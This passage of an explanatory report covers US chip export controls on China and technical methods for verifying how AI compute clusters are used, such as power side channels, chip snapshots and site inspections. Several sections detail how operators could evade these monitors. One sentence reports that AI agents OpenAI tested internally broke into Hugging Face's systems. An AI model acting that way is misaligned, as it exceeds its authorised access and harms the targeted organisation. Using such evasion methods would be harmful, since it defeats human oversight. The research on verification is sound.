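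By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to licensing records cited by Lau and colleagues. If all were H200s, they would equal nearly 880,000 H100e, about 60% of the estimated capacity of Colossus 2 and more than ten times that of Huawei's site at Horinger. Tencent's share would be nearly twice Horinger's capacity.

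None of these chips had shipped by that date. Nvidia has since said that it halted H200 shipments to China, but it is unclear whether any shipped between May and the halt. The approvals therefore show how much computing power Washington was willing to let China buy, but give little indication of how much China received.

### The rental gap

A Chinese company that cannot buy chips may still be able to use them in another country's data centre. The 2023 rule required a licence for chips sent to a third country "for an entity" with headquarters in China. It left unclear whether this included chips that a foreign data centre would own and rent out. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

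As direct sales to China fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Much of the demand came from data centres that served Chinese customers.

BIS now argues that the 2023 rule already required a supplier to get a licence if a Chinese company bought the chips or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. In November 2026, Nvidia told data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

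A limit of one half does little to restrict the size of a cluster. A Chinese company could rent just under half of a site the size of Nusajaya and get nearly 140,000 H100e, slightly more than the estimate for Alibaba's own site at Zhangbei.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The BIS interim rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* sets a much lower limit. BIS released it on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre outside the United States that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

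National Law Review converts the limit into hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 3,888,000 | 4 |

At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, 758 H100s could carry out about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, about 12% of the compute estimated for GPT-4. A training run the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's would take them just over a year. The limit still allows experiments, smaller models and a modest amount of inference.

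The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", including sites that share work over a digital connection. This avoids the gap in the 2023 reporting order, which counted only clusters in a single data centre. The rule may still be hard to enforce, because a customer could rent 700 chips from each of ten providers and combine them with a method such as DiLoCo, and each provider would see only its own contract.

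#### What suppliers and data centres must check

BIS now expects chip suppliers to obtain records of how a data centre screens its clients, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls those clients. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use until the supplier resolves the doubt.

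The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre starts to rent more than the limit to restricted companies, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs its approval. This applies even if the operator had no part in importing the chips, and American-owned data centres abroad are not exempt. Sites that already provided "significant" computing power to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

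Under the main exemption, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a data centre can exceed the limit without a licence if restricted companies use the computing power only for a commercial recommender system, such as one that suggests products to shoppers, and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate new content do not qualify.

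Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever the chips are for, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there high. Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports each month what it shipped and to whom. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved entities. The exception could matter a great deal to Stargate UAE.

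The rule does not cover computing power rented from data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. Its legal basis is also uncertain. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access, but the bill has not become law. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority.

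### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that began as part of a Chinese gaming business, shows how slowly the controls can work. According to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*, the company bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment, a figure from a Bloomberg review of trade records, and rented much of it to Alibaba. At Epoch AI's estimate of hardware costs, that would buy about 175 MW of IT power, slightly more than Horinger has.

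US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Whether it rented chips in data centres outside China to Chinese customers is a separate question, and many companies believed such rentals were legal. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department has not charged it.

The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list the next month. The New York Times reported that Commerce agents had spent months on the case before Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

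On 23 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List. Selling them products covered by US export rules now requires a licence, which BIS will normally refuse. The listing came 17 months after Nvidia's own ban. One of the six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba unit. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that Alibaba denies ever diverting restricted chips.

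Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out that BIS had left out a footnote it usually adds to extend such listings to more foreign-made products. He argued that the listing would therefore hardly affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. BIS replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is illegal, wherever it was made (Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*). Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* largely supports BIS's position, because a separate worldwide rule already covers the most advanced chips. The missing footnote probably matters mainly for less advanced chips.

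### Checking where chips are

An inspector could catch diversion sooner if chips could prove roughly where they are. One method uses timed signals. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

**maximum distance = round-trip time × speed of light ÷ 2**

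A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds cannot be in China. Light covers 300 km in a millisecond, so the chip can be no more than 300 km from the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, and a signal through optical fibre would need at least 26 milliseconds to get there and back.

The method can usually tell distant countries apart but cannot identify a building. Indirect cable routes and slow equipment make a chip look farther away than it is, and every extra millisecond adds 150 km to the possible distance. Operators can delay a reply on purpose, but they cannot make a distant chip seem close unless they extract the chip's key and use it to reply from another machine. Good coverage requires several servers, and the check is weakest near borders.

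A location check also does not identify who is using the chip. If a Malaysian data centre rents its chips to a Chinese developer, every chip will still pass the check. Location checks therefore help against smuggling, but enforcing the remote-access rule depends on customer records.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of chips for US government audits. The requirement relies on known customers cooperating in future, so it may not help find chips that smugglers have already moved. If a chip stopped reporting, auditors would at least have a reason to ask where it was.

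### The bills in the defence package

Congress may soon make some of this compulsory. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported on 4 December 2026 that congressional leaders and the last committee chairman whose consent was needed had agreed to attach three chip bills to the year-end defence package:

- **The Chip Security Act** would have the Commerce Department require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
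- **The AI OVERWATCH Act** would block sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern, and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips overseas.
- **The MATCH Act** would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, including by companies in allied countries such as ASML in the Netherlands.

Both houses still had to pass the package, although Congress has passed one every year for the past half century. Lau and colleagues call the OVERWATCH ban permanent, while Eastland's slightly later report says it would last at least 18 months. An earlier version focused on requiring the government to notify Congress before approving certain exports, as it does for major arms sales.

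The chip industry's trade association has called the proposed security mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's announcement weakens that objection, at least for software that reports a chip's location, but it does not show that a determined smuggler would be unable to defeat the software.

### Do the controls preserve a lead?

Supporters argue that controls keep China short of computing power while its own chip industry is still small. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's output in 2028 will still be only about 1% of Nvidia's, which supports their argument for the next few years. The 880,000 chips that Washington approved would therefore have added substantially to China's supply.

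Critics answer that the controls are helping to create the competitor they are meant to hold back. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, compares them with the strict export rules Congress imposed on American satellites in 1998. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and the American industry lost business. He sees the same pattern in Huawei's shipments of AI chips within China, which rose from more than 300,000 in the first half of 2025 to 572,000 a year later. He also argues that lost sales leave American companies less money for research, and that customers who build on Chinese chips will be hard to win back.

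Huawei has grown, but its 572,000 chips would together have less than 40% of the capacity of Colossus 2 even if each one matched an H100. The increase also doesn't show how much the controls contributed, because China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022 and AI demand has grown everywhere.

The disagreement depends largely on what limits Chinese production. Every blocked Nvidia sale helps Huawei grow if it mainly lacks customers, but if it mainly lacks memory and chipmaking machines, extra orders cannot raise its output much until Chinese suppliers catch up. Current evidence suggests that memory is the main constraint, which supports the controls in the short term and makes the equipment rules at least as important as the chip rules. The critics' argument is stronger over a decade, because guaranteed demand could help Chinese suppliers overcome those shortages.

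A lead in chips also does not guarantee a similar lead in models. Controls can limit how many large training runs and users a Chinese developer can support, but the best Chinese open-weight model was only about four months behind the frontier in July 2026.

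## Checking what a cluster is being used for

Satellite images, chip sales and customer records can show where a large cluster is and who rents it, but not whether it is training a new model, answering users' questions or idle. If governments agreed to limit large training runs, they would need ways to check what one another's chips were being used for, so that each could tell whether the others were keeping to the limit.

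Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, divide this task into parts. The verifier, which might be a government or an international agency, has to confirm that a cluster's operator really did the work it declared and that this work followed the rules. It also has to confirm that the operator's known data centres did nothing else, and that the operator has no hidden ones. Researchers have proposed five main kinds of check:

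| Check | What the verifier collects | What it can show | What it might expose | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations by cloud providers | Customers' names, chips rented, hours | Who had enough computing power for a large run | Customer lists and the size of projects | Some customer records already required for export controls |
| Power and network measurements | Electrical signals, fingerprints of data traffic | Whether activity fits the declared work | When the chips work, and perhaps details of the model | Bench tests on single chips, simulations of whole sites |
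| Inspectors on site | Serial numbers, equipment, chips' logs | That the chips are there and nobody has tampered with them | Site layout and hardware | Possible now, but hard to scale up |
| Sampled recomputation | Training data, settings, checkpoints | That a declared run really produced the model | Almost everything, unless it takes place in a sealed cluster | Research methods with known weaknesses |
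| Functions built into chips | Signed records of each chip's activity | What ran on each chip | Models and code, if the security fails | Some components exist, but no full system |

### Declarations by cloud providers

Cloud companies already record which customer rents which chips, and for how long, for billing. Those records set an upper limit on what a customer could have trained. Someone who rents 20,000 H100s for 30 days could carry out about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation, roughly the estimate for GPT-4, while someone who rents 200 for the same period could carry out only 1% of that.

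A cloud provider's customer records do not show what the customer did, and their accuracy depends on the provider's honesty. A company that trains models on its own chips has no customer to report. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international verification. Only two would have cloud providers check their customers' identities, while five include reports on how much computing power is in use.

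### Power and network measurements outside the chips

The operator controls the software on its chips and could make it report false readings. A verifier can avoid this problem by using its own meter. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including on models that were not in its training data.

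Training differs from inference mainly in the optimiser's update at the end of each step. The update depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic speed, so it leaves a distinct pattern in the electrical current. Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways to disguise training as inference. The classifier still caught at least 99% of cases for three of them. For the fourth, it caught 48% to 88%, depending on the model, and an extra rule raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

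A probe like this could also leak secrets, since other researchers have used physical signals from chips to work out a neural network's structure and even its parameters.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a method that needs no examples of forbidden work. The verifier first records the chip's supply current while it does its declared work, then raises an alarm whenever the current looks different. On one H200 running a small model, the method caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in the main test, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

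At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. A verifier could perhaps ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run should trigger many at once, but a test on one chip cannot show how well this would work.

The method also depends on a good reference recording. If the recording leaves out some of the declared work, the alarm goes off almost constantly and the verifier will notice. But if the operator has corrupted the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of trouble. The verifier can test the alarm by running known training, although Kimpson found that this does not expose every kind of corruption.

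#### One meter for a whole site

A site-level power meter would be cheaper than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to use such a meter to detect the regular power swings of a training run. The method needs only two readings a second. In simulations where the training was not disguised, it detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

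The best of the eight disguises tested hid up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small experiments, training with that disguise took 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same loss.

These results come from a simulated data centre, and power readings from real sites may be harder to interpret. The simulated steps last about a second, while Llama 3 405B's took about six seconds and DeepSeek-V3's about 20, so the method would also have to detect slower power swings. The simulation also normally assumes that nothing smooths these swings before they reach the meter. Meta already smooths them to protect the grid, so an honest operator might erase the signal the verifier needs.

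Because so much of reinforcement learning is inference, a site could contribute a lot to a training run while its chips appeared to be serving users.

#### How much work the electricity could hide

A verifier could instead compare a site's total energy use with the amount of work it declared. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much extra work such a check could miss. Leaving aside uncertainty about cooling and other overheads, the limit set by energy is

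**hidden operations = declared operations × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation**

Suppose an operator declares 100 operations, each of which could plausibly use between 1.0 and 1.3 units of energy. The verifier has to accept a total of up to 130 units. If the declared work used only 100, the operator could run up to 50 hidden operations with the remaining 30, since a hidden operation can use as little as 0.6.

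A cluster's energy use is consistent with a wide range of computation, because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the chip's voltage and the data itself. Using measurements of Nvidia A100s, Kimpson and colleagues found that hidden work could, in the worst case, equal 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work in a shorter number format runs faster than the declared work. This is a theoretical limit, but in a test designed to match the expected energy use, hidden work still reached at least 41%.

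If the verifier can also rerun the declared work under known conditions, the limit on hidden computation falls to as little as 5.9%. Even that may be too much for a very large cluster. If the same share applied to 100,000 H100s, an operator could hide up to 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, over twice the estimate for training GPT-4.

#### Recording the traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a check on the data entering and leaving a cluster. The verifier's equipment timestamps all traffic and calculates a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The operator keeps the data, and the hashes reveal almost nothing about the model. If the verifier later asks about some of the traffic, the operator has to show that the declared work accounts for it.

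A verifier could also tap the network between the chips, which would show more of the training run. Baker and colleagues think operators could add such taps to existing clusters, but the most secure versions would need new hardware beside the chips.

### Inspectors on site

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, governments could start inspecting data centres now, because ordinary inspections need no new technology. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which combines site visits with cameras, satellite images and records of nuclear material. But visits take a lot of staff and leave gaps between them. The most demanding audits, which would include destructive tests on some hardware and continuous monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible.

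An inspector can count chips and follow cables but can't see what a chip was calculating last month. To learn that, the inspector needs records that the operator could not have altered.

### Shavit's scheme

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out the first full scheme for producing and checking such records. The title refers to a language model from the AI company DeepMind. The scheme works as follows:

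1. At random times, software built into each chip takes a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory and stores a hash of it.
2. The developer keeps a "training transcript" of each run, with its settings, its data in order and regular checkpoints.
3. An international registry records who owns each chip. Inspectors pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
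4. For each hash, the developer provides the transcript of the run that produced it. The verifier tests whether the transcript is genuine, then checks whether the run broke any rules.

The scheme relies on the fact that a model's parameters at any point in training depend on everything that happened in training before then. A developer would find it very hard to invent a different, harmless training history that led to exactly the same parameters.

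#### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors need to find only one chip with evidence from a forbidden run. Shavit's example is a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by a company with 100,000 H100s. If the company spreads the run over a year, it needs only 314 of those chips at full speed. Each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, so the chance that it took at least one in the past 30 days is 95%. A randomly chosen chip therefore has evidence with probability

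**314 ÷ 100,000 × 0.95 = 0.3%**

The chance that *n* inspections all miss the run is (1 − 0.003)ⁿ. This falls to 10% after about 770 inspections, so roughly 64 a month give a 90% chance of catching it. A faster run would be no harder to catch. If the company finished in 30 days, it would need about 3,800 chips, and inspectors would need about 62 inspections that month for the same chance of catching it.

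Shavit gives the number of inspections per year for runs of different sizes:

| Training compute | Owner has 100,000 chips | Owner has 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP | Too few chips for a one-year run | 58 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they use more of the chips. Shavit estimated that catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world would take 232,000 chip inspections a year, assuming a future stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, an agency would need 232 inspectors, compared with about 280 at the IAEA in 2021.

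The world had about 20 million AI chips by August 2026. If all were as fast as an H100, catching a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 15,300 inspections a year, which 15 inspectors could do, so staffing is not the main obstacle. This calculation assumes that every chip is in the registry and has working logging software, and neither is true today.

The odds also apply only to runs at least twice as large as the legal limit, because snapshots taken before a run passes the limit don't prove a violation. An agreement could allow for this by having inspectors look for runs half as large.

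#### Proving where the model came from

Repeating a whole training run to check a transcript would take as much computation as the original. In a method called "proof of learning", the verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeats only the steps between them. Checking 1% of the Llama 3 405B run, for example, would mean repeating about 9,000 steps, which originally took 15 hours on 16,384 H100s. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about ten days at the same efficiency.

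The transcript contains most of what a developer wants to keep secret. Shavit therefore proposes a "trusted cluster" that the developer and the verifier have both examined and that is cut off from outside networks. The developer first gives the verifier only hashes of the transcript, and later loads the real data into the trusted cluster. The cluster confirms that the hashes match, repeats the chosen steps and reports only the results.

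The proof is the least developed part of the scheme. Repeating a step never gives exactly the same result because of tiny differences between chips, so the verifier has to accept a near match. Researchers have already made fake proofs that pass published versions of proof of learning. Shavit needs a stronger version, which he leaves as an open problem, because the cheater would know the true transcript and might use more computing power on a fake than on the original run.

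A developer could make cheating harder by committing to its settings and data before training begins, when it can't yet know what the snapshots will contain. This method does not suit reinforcement learning, where much of the data is generated during the run. This limitation is far more serious now than in 2023.

### Functions built into chips

Nvidia's chips already report their power use, temperature and memory activity. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier on more than 1,400 labelled records of such readings, totalling over 100 hours and including 59 training jobs disguised as something else. Its average accuracy was about 98%, but it caught only 43% of the jobs that used the hardest disguise to detect. The operator's own software also delivers these readings, so it could replace them with readings recorded during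 permitted work.

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Saleh K. (2026) looks for signs of activity in a chip's timing and memory use that do not depend on trusted software. These measurements can indicate that a chip is busy, but a verifier needs to know much more.

Better security would let a chip sign its records so that the operator could not forge them. Many chips already have some of the necessary features, such as "secure boot", which lets a chip start only with approved software. Baker and colleagues think built-in functions could eventually show most precisely what a chip did. But an operator with unlimited physical access can defeat much of today's chip security, and a government may not trust features that a rival country's company designed. Existing chips without the necessary features might need replacing.

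### Combining the checks

No single check is reliable enough to verify an agreement between rivals. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, propose six layers of checks that work largely independently: security functions in chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If three layers each missed a violation 30% of the time, and their failures were fully independent, all three would miss it 2.7% of the time.

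The layers that rely on people could start soonest. A whistleblower programme needs no new technology, and a large training run involves many engineers who might report a violation. Its success would depend on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues expect determined operators to find ways around the technical layers until there has been much more research.

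Other proposals use a similar mix. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the 2025 proposal by Harack and colleagues includes inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements on and off the chip, cryptographic proof of training and whistleblower protection. Unlike three other proposals, it would not have the verifier rerun declared work.

Engineers have begun to build parts of such a system. In August 2026, Perrigo reported in TIME that a small group was working on the technology (*The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*). The company Amodo Design gives researchers access to chips with measuring equipment attached, including the H200 that Gargiulo, Kulp and Kimpson used. These bench tests are useful prototypes, but a working system would have to cover thousands of chips at a site whose operator was trying to defeat it.

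### Looking for undeclared clusters

Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden sites the weakest point of any agreement. A verifier can place meters and cameras at a site it knows about, and as a last resort the authorities can cut off the power. For a hidden site, it first needs a clue from one of four kinds of evidence:

- **Power:** a site's electricity use may not fit the business it claims to be.
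- **Heat:** infrared images can show whether a building's cooling equipment is working.
- **Chip records:** inspectors could count advanced chips at the factory and follow them to their owners.
- **Intelligence:** agencies can study purchases and communications, recruit informants and protect whistleblowers.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 MW but may miss smaller ones. The estimate does not give a probability of detection. A 10 MW site can hold about 10,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, these could match GPT-4's estimated training compute in about two months, or that of the much more capable DeepSeek-V4-Pro in about four weeks. Linking several small sites would allow a larger run.

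Chip records could help find sites that satellites miss. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million AI chips, of which 15.7 million belong to an identified company. Another 1.1 million are in China, and nearly 3.4 million belong to small or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Most of these are probably in legitimate use, but 10,000 would be enough for a site at the limit of what satellites can detect.

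Inspectors could track new chips from the factory much more easily than they could find chips already sold. If world capacity keeps doubling every seven months, chips sold after tracking began would provide three quarters of that capacity within 14 months. The untracked chips would still be enough for many hidden clusters, but these would fall further behind the largest known sites.

### Calls for a slowdown, and the objections

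Demand for verification grew in July 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Staff at leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that called for "the option to buy time to address emerging risks". Deseret News (2026) counted 1,376 signatories, at least a quarter of them anonymous.

No company can easily slow down alone, because its competitors may carry on. Fortune (2026) reported that the labs therefore wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and apply the same rules to everyone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)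 described executives and researchers who wanted governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint.

That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI, and the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents.

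None of these is a verification agreement. Evaluators inside a company might learn what its clusters are training, but only with the company's permission. Talks between governments do not give either side access to the other's data centres.

Many sceptics fear that a slowdown would give China the lead. Supporters reply that verification is meant to prevent this, because each side would slow down only if it could confirm that the other had too. They point to nuclear arms control, where rivals accepted inspections because the inspections benefited them. Shavit adds that nuclear inspectors faced a similar technical problem, since the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. But inspectors had decades to develop their methods, and AI chips change every year or two.

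Baker and colleagues warn that verification could also leak companies' secrets, hold back innovation and concentrate information and power among those who run it. They would limit it to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and have several parties approve any enforcement. Very strict checks might make states less willing to sign an agreement. Shavit expects developers to accept a 1% increase in the cost of training much more readily than a 20% increase.

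Even perfect verification would show only that developers had followed a rule. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that following the rule may not be enough to make the developers' models safe.

Falling training costs are a harder problem, because each year smaller and less visible clusters can produce the same capabilities. Shavit replies that society most needs time to adjust to the newest capabilities, and that these are likely to come first from runs too large to hide. If he is right, a verified limit could delay a dangerous capability, but only until smaller, hidden clusters could reach it.
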